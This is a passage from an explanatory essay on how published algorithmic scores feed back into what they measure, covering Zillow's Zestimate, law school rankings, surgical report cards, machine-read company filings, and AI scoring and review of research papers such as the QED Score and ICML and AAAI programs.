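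Authors are most likely to imitate winners when they can see the winning work, revise easily and get quick feedback, as the students could. Scientists can read every preprint on a list like "The 1%", and with AI they can copy the style of the abstracts in an afternoon, but the experiments are harder to copy. The framing of papers should therefore become uniform first, while choices of topic should converge only over years, if at all. Funders rarely publish successful proposals, so their applicants have less to copy.

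The instability in publishers' games comes from competition for a limited number of places, and scoring doesn't always involve such competition. If a funder supported every proposal above a fixed score, one applicant's best text wouldn't depend on what the others wrote. Applicants could stop rewriting once they had found their best text, though they might all end up with the same one. A list limited to the top 1% of papers brings back the competition, because a paper can get in only by keeping another out.

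## Market data: house valuations, ratings and machine-read company reports

House sales provide a test of public predictions in a real market. The property website Zillow publishes an algorithmic valuation, the Zestimate, for about 104 million American homes. Sellers can look it up before they choose an asking price, and buyers see it just below that price on the listing page. Zillow uses asking and sale prices to update its estimates for the listed home and similar ones.

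Much like a human appraiser, the algorithm averages the prices of comparable homes. In March 2022 Zillow reported a median error of 6.9% for homes that were not for sale and 1.9% for homes that were. The error is lower for listed homes partly because the algorithm uses their asking prices. If a seller based the asking price on an earlier Zestimate, the algorithm itself caused some of the agreement between its estimate and the sale price.

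### How closely sellers and buyers follow the estimate

Homes with high Zestimates usually sell for high prices, but this may be because they are good homes and not because the Zestimate affects the price. Fu, Jin and Liu (2022), in *Does Human-Algorithm Feedback Loop Lead to Error Propagation?*, separated the two explanations by using changes in Zillow's algorithm. They recorded Zillow's pages for about 800,000 homes in Austin, Boston and Pittsburgh roughly every two weeks from March 2019 to March 2021. Zillow updated the algorithm in April, June and October 2019, and each update changed how features such as floor area affected the estimate. Similar homes listed a few weeks apart could therefore have different Zestimates because the algorithm had changed. The method assumes that buyers and sellers did not change how they valued those features in the same way and at the same time as the algorithm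 did.

A Zestimate that was 1% higher before listing raised the asking price by 0.733% on average. Among only homes listed within about a month of an update, where the study's assumption is most likely to hold, the figure was 0.579%. Buyers responded much less. For a given asking price, a 1% higher Zestimate after listing raised the sale price by 0.081%.

The estimate for buyers is also less certain. It comes from 1,059 sales in Boston and Pittsburgh, because Texas does not require people to disclose sale prices. Without the June update, it drops to 0.054% and is no longer statistically significant. Fu and colleagues found no clear effect on whether a home sold or how long the sale took.

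Sellers may follow the estimate more closely than buyers do, because they can lower an asking price later, whereas a buyer who overpays has lost the money. Buyers can also inspect the home and compare it with others before they commit.

### Following a 10% error through a sale

The table applies the equations from Fu and colleagues' simulation to a hypothetical home that Zillow values 10% too high, and that would be listed at $510,000 and sell for $500,000 if nobody had seen a Zestimate. The equations include a third coefficient, 0.565, for how much the Zestimate rises when the asking price does.

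| Stage | Without the error | With the error |
|---|---|---|
| Zestimate before listing | $500,000 | $550,000 |
| Asking price | $510,000 | $546,650 |
| Zestimate after listing | $500,000 | $570,700 |
| Sale price | $500,000 | $505,700 |

Because the Zestimate is too high, the seller asks for too much. The algorithm then uses the high asking price as new evidence of the home's value and raises its estimate further, to 14% too high. But buyers give the estimate little weight, so the home sells for only about 1% too much.

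The simulation values homes that are not for sale by averaging recent sale prices with asking prices, after lowering the asking prices to the level at which homes usually sell. If the two kinds of price count equally, the next three rounds of estimates for similar homes will be 4.2%, 1.7% and 0.7% too high. Each round can take months, because homes have to be listed and sold first. In the full simulation, an error that averaged 20% across 10,000 homes took about 60 weeks to disappear.

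Fu and colleagues attribute the fading to every effect in the chain being smaller than one. Their equations show that this is not quite enough, because the error grew when the Zestimate was updated after listing. For the error to fade, it must be smaller after a full pass through the loop, which is the contraction condition from the theory of retraining. Averaging also helps, because errors in opposite directions cancel out and an error in one home is diluted among the others, but it does not remove an error shared by a whole area. Zillow also tends to remove a Zestimate that is far from the asking price, which made prices recover faster in another simulation.

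The simulation assumes that the asking price affects the sale price only through the Zestimate. A direct effect could slow the recovery. In the data, a 1% higher asking price went with a 0.939% higher sale price for homes with the same Zestimate. The researchers did not treat this as a causal effect, because sellers who set higher asking prices often know something good about their home. If it were entirely causal, the home in the example would sell for about $540,000, and the next estimates would be 7.6% too high instead of 4.2%. Errors would still fade, but halving them would take about three times as many rounds.

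### The test in the pandemic

Fu and colleagues looked for evidence in real prices by studying homes that were already on the market when the United States declared a national emergency over COVID-19 in March 2020. The sellers had set their asking prices without knowing what was coming. In some zip codes, these homes sold for more relative to their asking prices than 2019 sales would have suggested, and in others they sold for less. If the feedback loop made such disturbances last, prices in the two groups of zip codes should have stayed apart or moved further apart.

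The price gaps between zip codes narrowed during 2020. Among homes listed in May and June, asking prices were about 4% higher and sale prices about 5% higher in the zip codes with a positive disturbance. For homes listed in September and October, the gaps were 2.7% for asking prices and 1.7% for sale prices, and neither was statistically significant.

This is good evidence against a runaway loop, but weaker evidence about the Zestimate's own effect. Every zip code had Zestimates, so nobody can tell whether the disturbances would have faded sooner without them. The margins of error at the end of 2020 were also too wide to rule out a lasting gap of a few percent.

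### When people trust a score because it looks accurate

Malik and Manzoor (2023), in *Does Machine Learning Amplify Pricing Errors in the Housing Market?*, reach a more worrying conclusion about the same algorithm. In their model, buyers and sellers value a home by combining their own estimate with the algorithm's. The weight α that they put on the algorithm depends on how accurate it appears to be:

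α = σₑ² / (σₑ² + s²),

where σₑ² is the variance of people's own errors and s² is the variance of the error that the platform reports.

The platform has to measure its error against sale prices because nobody can observe a home's true value. In a toy example adapted from the paper, a painting is worth $100 and the algorithm values it at $110. If people give the algorithm half the weight, the painting sells for about $105, so the algorithm's error appears to be $5 when it is really $10. People who see the smaller figure rely on the algorithm more, which moves sale prices closer to its estimates and shrinks the reported error further.

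The paper gives an example with million-dollar homes. People's own valuations are typically off by $10,000, and the algorithm's error looks like $20,000 before anyone has seen its estimates. Once the platform publishes the estimates, people give them a weight of 20%. This cuts the reported error to $16,000, which raises the weight to 28%. The process ends with a weight of 50% and a reported error of $10,000, while the true error is still about $18,700.

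The typical gap between a home's sale price and its true value rises from about $4,100 without the algorithm to about $9,600 with it, according to the paper's formulas. The gap grows because the algorithm leads buyers and sellers to share the same mistake, which doesn't cancel out the way their separate mistakes largely did as they learned from each other.

In this example, the algorithm's apparent error before publication is exactly twice as large as people's own. If it were any smaller, the model's only equilibrium would be one where people rely on the algorithm completely and its reported error is zero. A slightly better algorithm, with an apparent error of $19,000 instead of $20,000, would therefore end up setting every price, and the market would be much less accurate, with prices typically more than $18,000 off.

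The two papers disagree less than their conclusions suggest about the effect of a single mistake. Malik and Manzoor also expect an error in one home's estimate to fade, because sellers have other information. They don't expect price bubbles either, because the errors are unrelated across homes. In their model, the overall randomness of prices grows. The pandemic test, which followed disturbances shared by whole zip codes, was not designed to detect that.

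The papers differ on whether people's response to the estimate can change. Fu and colleagues hold it fixed at the measured values, while Malik and Manzoor let reliance rise as the reported error falls. Malik and Manzoor's evidence for this is partial. They found that reliance on the Zestimate varies with the width of the price range Zillow shows around it. They also point to a June 2021 update, after which the average range widened from 22.7% to 24.7% of the home's value even though the estimates had become more accurate. Zillow may have been correcting earlier overconfidence, but Malik and Manzoor acknowledge that the change does not confirm their model.

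Fu and colleagues' own measurements suggest that reliance is far from complete. On average, a Zestimate that was $10,000 higher raised the expected sale price by $1,500, a reliance of 15%. In the model, this makes the reported error only 15% smaller than it would be if nobody followed the estimate. The 15% figure also suggests that leaving out the direct effect of asking prices made little difference. If that effect were as strong as the correlation in their data, the total response of sale prices would be about 80% rather than 15%.

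*Does Machine Learning Amplify Pricing Errors in the Housing Market?* concludes from its model that feedback increases the algorithm's true error. This result looks mistaken, because the sign of a term changes between two lines of the derivation. With the correct sign, the true error in the simplified formula falls slightly as reliance rises. The effect is tiny either way when each estimate averages many sales, and the overconfidence result does not depend on it.

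The platform could avoid overconfidence by measuring its accuracy only on homes whose estimates it had hidden. This would leave some homes without a Zestimate, and people might still look up the estimates for neighboring homes. It would also make the algorithm look less accurate, so the platform could lose visitors and advertising. An accelerator that publishes startup scores could similarly withhold a random share of them and report its track record on those companies alone.

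### Who gains from a published valuation

Whether a valuation affects prices is a separate question from whether it makes people better off. *Algorithmic Outputs as Information Source* (Yu, 2020) studied 120,482 homes sold around Philadelphia between May 2017 and May 2019, and also found that sale prices respond to outside shocks to the Zestimate. People relied on it more when their private information made it harder to agree on a price. This fits Morris and Shin's account of why people give a public number extra weight. But their model leaves out a benefit that agreement has in home sales, where a buyer and a seller who settle on a price sooner both save time.

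*Unequal Impact of Zestimate on the Housing Market*, a 2025 paper by Fu and a different group of colleagues, tries to measure such benefits. The researchers fitted a model of buyers' and sellers' decisions to 4,027 homes in 140 Pittsburgh neighborhoods, then used it to compare the market with and without Zestimates. As INFORMS's *New Research Finds Zillow's Zestimate Reduces Uncertainty and Improves Outcomes* (2025) reports, the Zestimate raised sellers' profits by an average of 4.36%. It raised buyers' surplus, the value they get beyond what they pay, by 5.94%. (An earlier release from Carnegie Mellon University gave slightly lower figures.)

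Both sides can gain because the Zestimate makes sellers less uncertain about what their home is worth, so they can hold out for a buyer who values it highly instead of accepting an early low offer. The estimate doesn't have to be right for this to work, since buyers got a larger surplus on 73% of the homes that Zillow had overvalued.

In the model, Zestimates raised sellers' profits by 4.78% in poor neighborhoods and 4.21% in rich ones, even though they are less accurate in poor neighborhoods. People there benefited more because they had been more uncertain to begin with. Judging whether the algorithm is fair therefore requires comparing it with what people would have known without it, as well as comparing its accuracy across groups.

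These gains are the model's estimates, since Pittsburgh had no market without Zestimates to observe. According to Miller, in *Machine Learning Algorithm That Prices Properties' Value Benefitted Market*, the model treats the Zestimate as an unbiased signal, leaves out bidding wars and has buyers consider one home at a time. In Malik and Manzoor's model, the average seller also gains from less uncertainty, but sellers who dislike risk can still lose because more of the final price depends on whether the algorithm happened to overvalue or undervalue their home.

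Algorithms can also change house prices when only investors see the valuations. Raymond (2025), in *The Market Effects of Algorithms*, relied on differences in when counties in Georgia, North Carolina, South Carolina and Tennessee moved their housing records from paper to databases. Investors who value houses by algorithm need digital records, and they entered a county's market after the county made the switch. They came to account for about 2% of all home sales.

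Before digitization, homes owned by minority sellers sold for 5.8% less than similar white-owned homes in the same neighborhood. Afterwards the gap was 3.2%. Algorithmic investors bought a disproportionate number of minority-owned homes, but too few to explain the whole change. Most of it came from ordinary buyers paying more for these homes, probably because they had to compete with the investors. Raymond's evidence suggests that the investors were not just overpaying for homes with hidden faults, since photographs of the homes did not explain the gap and the investors earned no less on homes they had bought from minority sellers.

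Here, acting on predictions seems to have corrected an existing bias instead of spreading a new error. The correction came through competition, without a published score, and depended on investors who would lose money if their valuations were wrong. Human investors bought more of the houses that algorithms find hard to value, and the prices of those houses rose by 4%.

### Law schools under a published ranking

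A seller can renovate a house or correct the facts on its Zillow page, but can't change most of what determines its value. A law school has much more control over the numbers used to judge it. *U.S. News & World Report* has ranked American law schools every year since 1990. During the period that *Do Rankings Matter?* (2006) covers, the magazine gave the top 50 schools individual ranks and sorted the rest into three tiers. A school's score was based 40% on reputation, 25% on selectivity, 20% on graduates' employment and 15% on resources.

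The study used data from 1996 to 2003 and compared each school with itself in other years, which removes the effect of lasting differences such as location or prestige. Among the top 50, each place gained brought nearly 19 more applications. It also raised the share of admitted students who enrolled by 0.18 percentage points, and schools that moved up accepted a slightly smaller share of applicants. A school that fell five places could therefore expect about 95 fewer applications and would look less selective, which counts against it in a later ranking. One administrator whose school had dropped a tier called this "a vicious cycle", and the study found that the ranking became self-fulfilling for some schools in this way.

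Comparing each school with itself over time does not rule out the possibility that a school gained both rank and applicants because it was improving. But many changes in rank had little to do with quality. About 68% of the top 50 changed places in a typical year, often because of tiny differences in score. The differences separating schools were smallest near the middle of the distribution, where scores were closest together. Publishing the scores with their margins of error would have given applicants less reason to react to changes in rank.

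Reputation, the largest part of a school's score, may have limited the feedback loop because it responded little to the ranking. *Do Rankings Matter?* cites a 2001 study by Schmalbeck, which found that a drop in rank did not lower a school's reputation in the next year's survey. Most home buyers similarly give the Zestimate little weight.

Law schools also tried to improve their numbers directly. According to a former acting president of their national association, some encouraged unqualified people to apply so that they could reject them and look more selective. Others temporarily hired their own unemployed graduates to raise their employment figures. These are clear cases of gaming, but the shift from need-based scholarships to scholarships that attract students with high test scores is harder to classify. Those students may well improve a class, but each one who moves raises one school's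 average and lowers another's, so legal education as a whole gains nothing.

Espeland and Sauder interviewed law-school staff over several years and, in *Rankings and Reactivity* (2007), called such responses "reactivity". In their account, the ranking changed how schools spent money and how people there thought about quality, even when those people considered the ranking inaccurate. A dean who ignored it would still have to deal with applicants and employers who took it into account.

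### Surgeons who choose their patients

People can also improve a score by changing which cases enter it. In the early 1990s New York and Pennsylvania began publishing death rates for heart bypass surgery. Such report cards adjust for how sick the patients were, but a surgeon who sees risks the adjustment misses has a reason to turn away the patients who have them.

Dranove, Kessler and colleagues, in *Is More Information Better?* (2003), used national Medicare records to compare elderly heart patients in these two states with patients elsewhere, before and after the report cards. Because surgeons choose whom to operate on, the researchers followed everyone admitted with a heart attack, whether or not they had surgery, and found that surgery shifted toward healthier patients. Patients were also better matched to hospitals, an intended benefit of report cards. On balance, though, spending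 rose and health outcomes got worse, especially for sicker patients.

If the researchers had looked only at patients who had surgery, the surgeons could have appeared to be improving because their patients were lower-risk, even if no surgeon had falsified a record. Any evaluator that scores people by their success rate creates the same temptation to choose easier cases. The usual remedy is to adjust for difficulty, which works only as well as the data on difficulty.

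### Company reports written for machines

Company reports are the closest parallel to papers and proposals, because the company writes the text that the software reads. Investment firms have long used programs to download these reports from the US financial regulator's website and measure their tone. Cao, Jiang and colleagues, in *How to Talk When a Machine Is Listening*, used the pattern of earlier downloads to estimate how often machines would download a report. When expected machine downloads were one standard deviation higher, reports were 0.24 standard deviations easier for software to process.

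That correlation alone could arise because large, modern companies attract more machine readers and also produce tidier files. The evidence on tone is stronger because the change followed a specific event. In 2011 the finance researchers Loughran and McDonald published a list of words that signal bad news in financial writing, and investors built it into their programs. Companies with many machine readers then cut back on the listed words, relative to negative words from an older general-purpose dictionary. That difference is hard to explain unless the companies knew which words the programs were counting.

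Making tables easier to extract is at least partly an improvement, because it helps honest readers. Replacing "loss" with a word that isn't on the list doesn't change the loss itself. These filings show that organizations with money at stake do rewrite for machines once they learn what the machines measure, which the rewriting experiments could not show.

### From houses to papers, proposals and startups

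These markets differ partly because a house can't be reworded to suit its evaluator, as a company report can. That doesn't fully explain the difference, since the surgeons didn't rewrite anything either, and law schools would have gained applicants from a higher rank without any effort. House prices also have a check that the other cases lack, because a buyer inspects the home and pays for it within months of the estimate, and a mistaken Zestimate doesn't change the home itself. In the credit-rating model, by contrast, a harsh rating raises a borrower's costs and so helps cause the default it predicts.

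Papers seem to have the weaknesses of both company reports and law schools. Authors control the text, and papers have no sale price that would reveal their quality. Citations are the obvious substitute, but they take years to accumulate, and a high score could raise them just by bringing a paper more readers, as a higher rank brought law schools more applicants.

Rejected grant proposals, like rejected loans, usually leave no result to compare with their scores. The report cards suggest a further problem, which is that funders or researchers who are judged by how many projects succeed could improve their record by avoiding difficult projects, without anyone exaggerating in an application.

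Startup investors can meet the founders and test the product, and they lose money if they are wrong, so they may discount an inaccurate score as home buyers do. But funding helps a startup succeed, whereas a high sale price doesn't improve a house, so the next funding round is a poor test of whether a published score was accurate. Sales to customers who have never seen the score would be a better test, although they also depend partly on the money the score helped raise.

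The fading of errors in house prices depended on buyers giving the estimate little weight. Readers with thousands of preprints to choose from may give a score much more weight, so the same fading can't be assumed in any of these cases. The method Fu and colleagues used to measure this still applies. When a company replaces the model behind its AI evaluator, scores change even for papers and startups that haven't changed. Anyone who records the scores before and after can check whether readers and investors follow them.

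## AI scores and reviews of research papers in use

The QED Score, the number behind "The 1%", is the closest thing to a Zestimate for research papers. AI agents split each preprint into claims, check the evidence for them, and score the paper for originality and validity. QED Science combines the two into one weighted score. The company says it evaluated every preprint without the authors' names or affiliations, and that the score depends on claims and evidence rather than writing style.

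Removing the names may not hide who wrote a paper. *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (2026), a study of how AI reviewers' scores change between model versions, reports that recent models can tell who wrote some conference papers from the titles alone. QED's models might likewise recognize a preprint that was already online when their developers trained them.

### The company's evidence for the score

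The company's white paper describes three tests. In a critical blog post, *Does your paper really suck?*, A. Sina Booeshaghi (2026), a postdoctoral researcher at Berkeley, writes that all three compare the score with the SCImago Journal Rank, which rates a journal by its citations.

The first test used 975 published papers that a panel of experts had labelled "Limited", "Satisfactory" or "Strong". The table gives the chance that each measure ranks a random paper from the better group above a random paper from the worse group. Guessing would give 0.5.

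| Task | QED Score | Journal rank |
|---|---|---|
| Separating limited papers from the rest | 0.863 | 0.804 |
| Separating strong papers from the rest | 0.782 | 0.774 |

The score beats journal rank mainly at identifying weak papers. The two measures are nearly equal at identifying exceptional papers, which is what a list of the top 1% depends on. Booeshaghi adds that the white paper doesn't report how many papers had each label, whether the experts knew who wrote the papers, or whether QED's models were trained on them.

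The second test used 2,879 preprints that journals had since published. Their scores correlated with journal rank at 0.63 overall, ranging from 0.78 in genetics to 0.39 in systems biology. The company attributes the weaker results to journal rank being a noisy measure of quality. Booeshaghi replies that if journal rank is noisy, agreement with it can't validate the score either. This seems slightly too strict, because two imperfect measures of the same quality should correlate moderately. But they would also correlate if both were higher for papers on fashionable topics, and the correlation alone doesn't show which explanation is right.

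For the third test, the company took the 100 pairs of papers on which the score and journal rank disagreed most, and asked 15 experts which paper in each pair was better. It reported only the 70 pairs on which the experts were confident. They sided with the score in 75% of these pairs according to the company's press release, and in "more than 64%" according to Spichak. The experts therefore confidently backed the score in between 45 and 53 of the 100 pairs. This is some evidence that the score can correct a journal's mistake. It is weaker evidence about papers just above and below the cutoff for the list, where the differences are small.

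The release also calls journal rank unreliable because 12.9% of high-scoring papers ended up in lower-ranked journals. That argument works only if those papers' scores were accurate, which the tests were supposed to establish.

### Who made the list

Booeshaghi counted papers by the regions that QED's website assigns to them. Only 3 of the 936 papers with an African affiliation made the list, and 11 of the 2,215 with a South American one. If every region had the same success rate, the numbers would have been about 10 and 23. No African institution led any of the three African papers. One of them counted as African only because 1 of its 20 authors had a secondary affiliation in Egypt.

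Blekhman found the same pattern among institutions. Nine of the ten institutions with the most authors on the list are American, and Harvard, Stanford and MIT are near the top. Blekhman argues that experts from such places helped train the system, so it learned their preferences. Oded Rechavi, the company's co-founder, told Spichak that prestigious institutions are more likely to do high-quality work because they have more money and more experienced researchers.

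Counting affiliations can't settle this, because both explanations predict the same list. Testing for bias would require independent experts to judge papers of similar quality from different regions without knowing where they came from. The feedback loop may not depend much on which explanation is right, though. If funders follow the list, laboratories that already have money will get more of it, which should help them produce papers that score well the next year. Hardt's analysis of retraining describes the same problem.

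In the release's comparison of funders, the G. Harold & Leila Y. Mathers Foundation had 9 of its 32 papers on the list (28.1%), compared with 2.0% for the US National Institutes of Health. With 32 papers, the 95% confidence interval is about 16% to 45%. Small funders' rates also vary the most, so some of them will top any such comparison by luck.

Rechavi conceded to Spichak that the launch was "provocative" and "not the best way to do it", but said the score brings attention to researchers who might never publish in a prestigious journal. He called the score's correlation with journals decent. He also said the code is proprietary, so outsiders can't rerun the tests. Booeshaghi submitted the white paper to QED's own reviewing tool, which gave it 46 out of 100.

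### Has anyone acted on the score?

Blekhman worries most that funders, hiring committees and tenure committees will use the score as a filter, whatever the company intends. The company may have encouraged this. The satirical post *Open Science Advocate Develops Scalable Method For Ruining Everyone's Day* quotes Rechavi as suggesting that high scorers share their report "with your tenure, promotion, or hiring committee". The post is weak evidence because, although the quotation may be genuine, it appears alongside remarks from people who seem to be invented.

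There seems to be no public record yet of a committee using the score or of an author revising a paper to get onto the list. Less than six months have passed since the launch, which is less time than most hiring rounds take and much less than most research projects take. Spichak reports that some researchers were excited to be included. Blekhman, who objects that authors can't opt out, writes that the ranking makes posting preprints a bit less appealing. If many authors stopped posting for this reason, the list would change which papers it could score, much as AI evaluation deterred some people from applying in the experiment with GPT-4o.

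A British government unit wants to extend its work on AI measures of novelty to rigour and impact, according to Research Agenda's *The metascience unit sets out its thinking on AI-powered research evaluation* (2026). The unit plans to validate these measures before anyone relies on them. openRxiv, the parent organization of bioRxiv, has been more reserved. Its *How we’re approaching AI at bioRxiv and medRxiv* (2026) lists eight principles, including that staff, not automated tools, decide which submissions to accept. The document doesn't mention rankings of the preprints openRxiv hosts.

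QED's own products would make it easy for authors to adapt. Guy Ronen, QED's vice president of product, says in the Pulse 2.0 interview *QED Science* that authors can upload a paper before submission and get a free review. The review includes a score benchmarked against roughly 60,000 other papers. It also suggests how to reword a claim to fit the data, or which experiment would close a gap.

Both kinds of suggestion are meant to improve the paper itself, but rewording a claim takes an afternoon and a new experiment can take months. Authors who care mainly about the score will presumably start with the wording. They might also overstate their claims, since the experiments on rhetoric found that some AI reviewers give lower ratings to papers with more cautious claims.

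Ronen also says that users can mark each criticism as good or weak, and that the company uses these ratings to improve its models. The people being scored therefore supply data for retraining. An author has an interest in marking a damaging criticism as weak, although one who wants useful feedback before journal review has a reason to be honest. Ronen says the company does not train on the papers, while Blekhman says its terms of service grant it a licence to do so. Both could be true, since the company may not use that licence.

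### Reviews that only authors or committees see

QED began with private reviews, which have spread with less controversy. bioRxiv has offered its authors one since November 2025. Scalene, a newsletter about peer review, reports that bioRxiv added a second automated service, Reviewer3, in July 2026. In The Scientist's *q.e.d*, a researcher named Hanson describes uploading a paper he had already published. The tool suggested a genetic rescue experiment, which restores a missing gene to check that its absence caused the observed effect. Hanson considered this a real experiment that the paper could have included, but he did not find the tool's suggestions original.

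AAAI, a large conference on artificial intelligence, went further by showing AI reviews to the committee as well. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) describes how the conference produced one labelled AI review for each of the 22,977 papers in full review. The system examined each paper in five stages, ran code to check calculations and searched the web for related work, then criticized and revised its own draft. Producing all the reviews took less than a day and cost under $1 per review. The reviews contained no scores or recommendations, and every paper kept its human reviewers.

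In the survey that followed, 13.8% of the committee members who responded said the AI review had changed their evaluation or interpretation of a paper, and 55.6% said it had not. The respondents were self-selected, and their answers can't show whether the changes altered any decision. Still, the answers suggest that even an AI review without a score changes some judgments. Some respondents worried that authors would start writing to suit the AI's preferences instead of aiming for scientific quality.

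Such authors would focus on the kinds of flaws the AI detects. Biswas and colleagues inserted 783 errors into published papers, and the system found 76% of errors in correctness but only 45% of those concerning a paper's significance. Survey respondents likewise praised its detection of technical errors and complained about its judgment of novelty and importance. An author facing this reviewer would gain most by fixing technical errors, which would improve the paper. But if AI reviews had more influence than human ones, authors would have less reason to attempt important work that is hard to get entirely right.

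### What authors changed before ICML 2026

The best direct evidence that authors adapt to AI reviews comes from ICML, one of the largest machine-learning conferences. In January 2026, before the submission deadline, Google researchers offered authors reviews from their Paper Assistant Tool (PAT). The tool reviewed about 4,500 papers, usually within half an hour, and only the authors saw the reviews. Jayaram, Cohen-Addad and colleagues then surveyed the users and received 869 responses, which they report in *Retrospective on PAT x ICML 2026 AI Paper Assistant Program*.

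| What authors reported | Share |
|---|---|
| The tool improved the paper's clarity | 87.3% |
| It found a significant gap in the theory that took over an hour to fix (papers with theory) | 35.4% |
| It prompted new experiments (papers with experimental results) | 31% |

Most of these changes seem to improve the research. A repaired proof is better no matter who reads it, and a new experiment adds evidence that rewriting can't. The rewriting studies measured what authors could gain without improving the research. The ICML survey shows that many authors do improve it when they get specific advice and a deadline.

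The percentages probably overstate how common this was. Satisfied users may have been more likely to answer, and the survey accounts for at most about 270 papers with new experiments, or 6% of the papers that used the tool. The survey had no comparison group, and some authors would have found the same gaps in the last two weeks before the deadline anyway. Jayaram and colleagues don't report whether human reviewers rated the revised papers more highly.

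The tool's design may explain part of the good behavior. It gave authors comments on each section but no public score, so the only people they had to impress were the human reviewers who would read the paper next. One author liked the tool because it raised issues that those reviewers might question. Authors preparing for human review have a reason to fix the problems experts would notice, whereas a public AI score might lead them to fix only those the AI detects.

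### An experiment on reviewers, not on public scores

The same conference ran a large randomized experiment on its reviewers' use of AI. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiment, which compared two policies. The conservative policy banned language models from every stage of reviewing. The permissive policy let reviewers use them to understand a paper and polish their own writing, but not to judge the paper or draft the review. The conference assigned the policies at random for a subset of papers and reviewers.

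| Outcome | Conservative policy | Permissive policy |
|---|---|---|
| Papers accepted | 27.0% | 26.5% |
| Average paper score | 3.31 | 3.32 |
| Average reviewer confidence | 3.57 | 3.55 |

The permissive policy made almost no difference, except that reviews under it were 5.5% to 7% longer and the senior committee members who supervised them rated them very slightly better.

The experiment did not test whether AI scores affect decisions. Neither policy allowed an AI to score anything, so authors and readers had no AI judgment to see. Authors had also finished their papers before the reviewers started, so they could not adapt. A published score could have effects through authors, readers and later retraining, and the experiment included none of these routes.

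The comparison also wasn't a strong test of what happens when reviewers privately ask an AI for its opinion. In a survey after the conference, 22.5% of reviewers under the conservative policy admitted using a language model, and 36.5% of those under the permissive policy admitted at least one forbidden use. The share of reviewers who let an AI help with judgment may therefore have differed between the two groups by as little as 14 percentage points, and by at most 36.5. If these answers are typical, the comparison would have shown only between one seventh and a little over one third of any effect of that help.

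### AI reviews can beat paid experts, but AI scores share errors

AI reviews have become very good as advice. *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* (King and Worthington, 2026) compares AI and expert reviews of 124 draft papers. The drafts came from a service that pays outside experts to give university researchers confidential feedback. Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed them in two setups, one with only the manuscript and the experts' instructions, and the other with a purpose-built prompt and web search. GPT-5.5, from a different company, compared the reviews without knowing who wrote them, and former journal editors judged a sample.

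The AI reviews scored much higher than the experts' reviews on every criterion. They contained no invented sources, and their rate of incorrect claims was about a third of the experts'. King and Worthington rewrote the human reviews in the AI's style to check whether the AI judge simply favored AI prose. The human reviews were also unusually good, since 88% of the authors who answered a survey rated the ones they received as high or very high quality.

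The study compares critiques, though, not scores. The service had told its experts to help the author and not to dwell on whether a paper met a particular journal's standard. King and Worthington also didn't measure whether the AI's advice led to better revisions. Their result strongly supports the kind of private feedback that ICML offered, but gives less support to a public ranking, which depends on placing thousands of papers in the right order.

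In *Second Opinions or Echoes?*, Mueller (2026) compared AI and human reviews of 1,404 submissions to six machine-learning conferences. A single AI's scores agreed with human reviewers' scores as well as another human's did. But a panel of eight AI reviewers from different model families was only as good as 2.4 to 3.0 human reviewers, because the AI reviewers' errors were two to four times as correlated as the humans' errors. Together, the eight missed 33% to 47% of the weaknesses that humans raised.

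A simple formula shows how shared errors limit a panel. If every reviewer is equally accurate and any two reviewers' errors have a correlation of c, the average of n scores has an error variance of

c + (1 − c)/n

relative to a single score. Suppose c is 0.1 for humans and 0.35 for AI reviewers. Eight AI scores then have a relative variance of 0.43, which is between that of two humans (0.55) and three (0.40). Even a thousand AI reviewers could not get below 0.35. Mueller tried six remedies, including more diverse models and instructions against conformity, and none restored independent judgment while improving the panel's scores.

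Agreement among three AI rankings is weaker evidence than it seems, because AI reviewers can share errors. Shared errors may also explain why abstracts tuned to score well with one AI reviewer got higher ratings from others.

### How repeatable the scores are

AI reviewers share errors, and the same model can also give a paper a different score when it reads it again. In October 2026, Zongrui Yang's team at the University of Auckland had AI models each review 200 conference papers ten times, for almost 14,000 reviews in all. *56.5% Score Drift* (Voss, 2026) reports that the most consistent model, GPT-6-Sol, gave 56.5% of the papers the same score all ten times. Two other OpenAI models did so for a little over 30%.

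The 56.5% figure is the share of papers whose scores did not drift, contrary to the article's title. Ten identical scores in a row is a demanding standard. If all papers were equally stable, a model would have to return its usual score about 94% of the time to reach 56.5%. Scores stayed within one point across all ten runs for 91.5% to 100% of papers, depending on the model.

Other models vary more. In *Style over Substance?* (2026), scores from ten repeated reviews of the same paper had a typical standard deviation of about 0.5 points for GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and 1.24 points for Gemini 3.5 Flash. *Gemini Scientific Peer Reviews*, a public catalogue of AI scores for biomedical papers, reports repeatability of 0.967 in one test and 0.858 in another. Repeatability here is the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between papers rather than chance, so 1 would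 mean no noise.

Even a correlation of 0.858 between two runs is too low for a reliable list of the top 1%. If scores follow a bell curve, only about 46% of the papers on the first run's list would make the second's. At 0.967, about 73% would. The company's own score may be more or less repeatable than this, but any list this selective will include many papers by luck and exclude a similar number by bad luck. Averaging several runs would reduce this noise, but not errors that recur on every run.

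### How accuracy and noise change the incentive to adapt

How noise affects authors depends on how close their papers' scores are to the cutoff. Suppose a list admits papers that score at least 8 out of 10, and that rewriting a paper adds half a point to its average score, which is close to the largest gain from a single automatic rewrite in the experiments. The table shows how rewriting changes a paper's chance of getting in at the lowest and highest noise levels above.

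| Average score before rewriting | Chance when the noise is 0.5 points | Chance when the noise is 1.24 points |
|---|---|---|
| 7.75 | 31% → 69% | 42% → 58% |
| 6.5 | 0.1% → 2% | 11% → 21% |

With a precise evaluator, an author just below the cutoff gains 38 percentage points from rewriting, and an author well below it gains 2. With a noisy evaluator, those gains are 16 and 10 points. Since most papers are far below a cutoff for the top 1%, a noisy evaluator could give more authors a reason to game it, though each would gain less than an author near the cutoff gains with a precise one.

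Noise should also make readers trust a list less, which would lower the value of being on it, but only if they know about the noise. They can't judge how noisy a list is if it shows only who is in and who is out, without margins of error.

An AI score's accuracy affects authors mainly by changing how much other people rely on the score. If people rely more on a score that looks accurate, as in Malik and Manzoor's model, an author gains more from a high one. Whether this leads to better research depends on how much running a missing experiment raises the score compared with rewriting the abstract. An evaluator can agree closely with experts and still be easy to game if it relies on incidental features of careful authors' papers. The accuracy studies can't rule this out, because few of the authors whose work they tested can have been trying to please an AI. Mueller's study used conference submissions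 from 2021 to 2025, and the authors in King and Worthington's study were writing for human reviewers.

*Same Papers, Different Verdicts* warns against treating AI scores as stable measures of quality and recommends that users record the model version and recheck their cutoffs. Model changes may favor honest work, because a completed experiment still strengthens a paper after a phrase tuned to one version stops raising its score. An author who expects several updates before a tenure decision therefore has more reason to run the experiment.

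## AI screening of grants, startups and products in use

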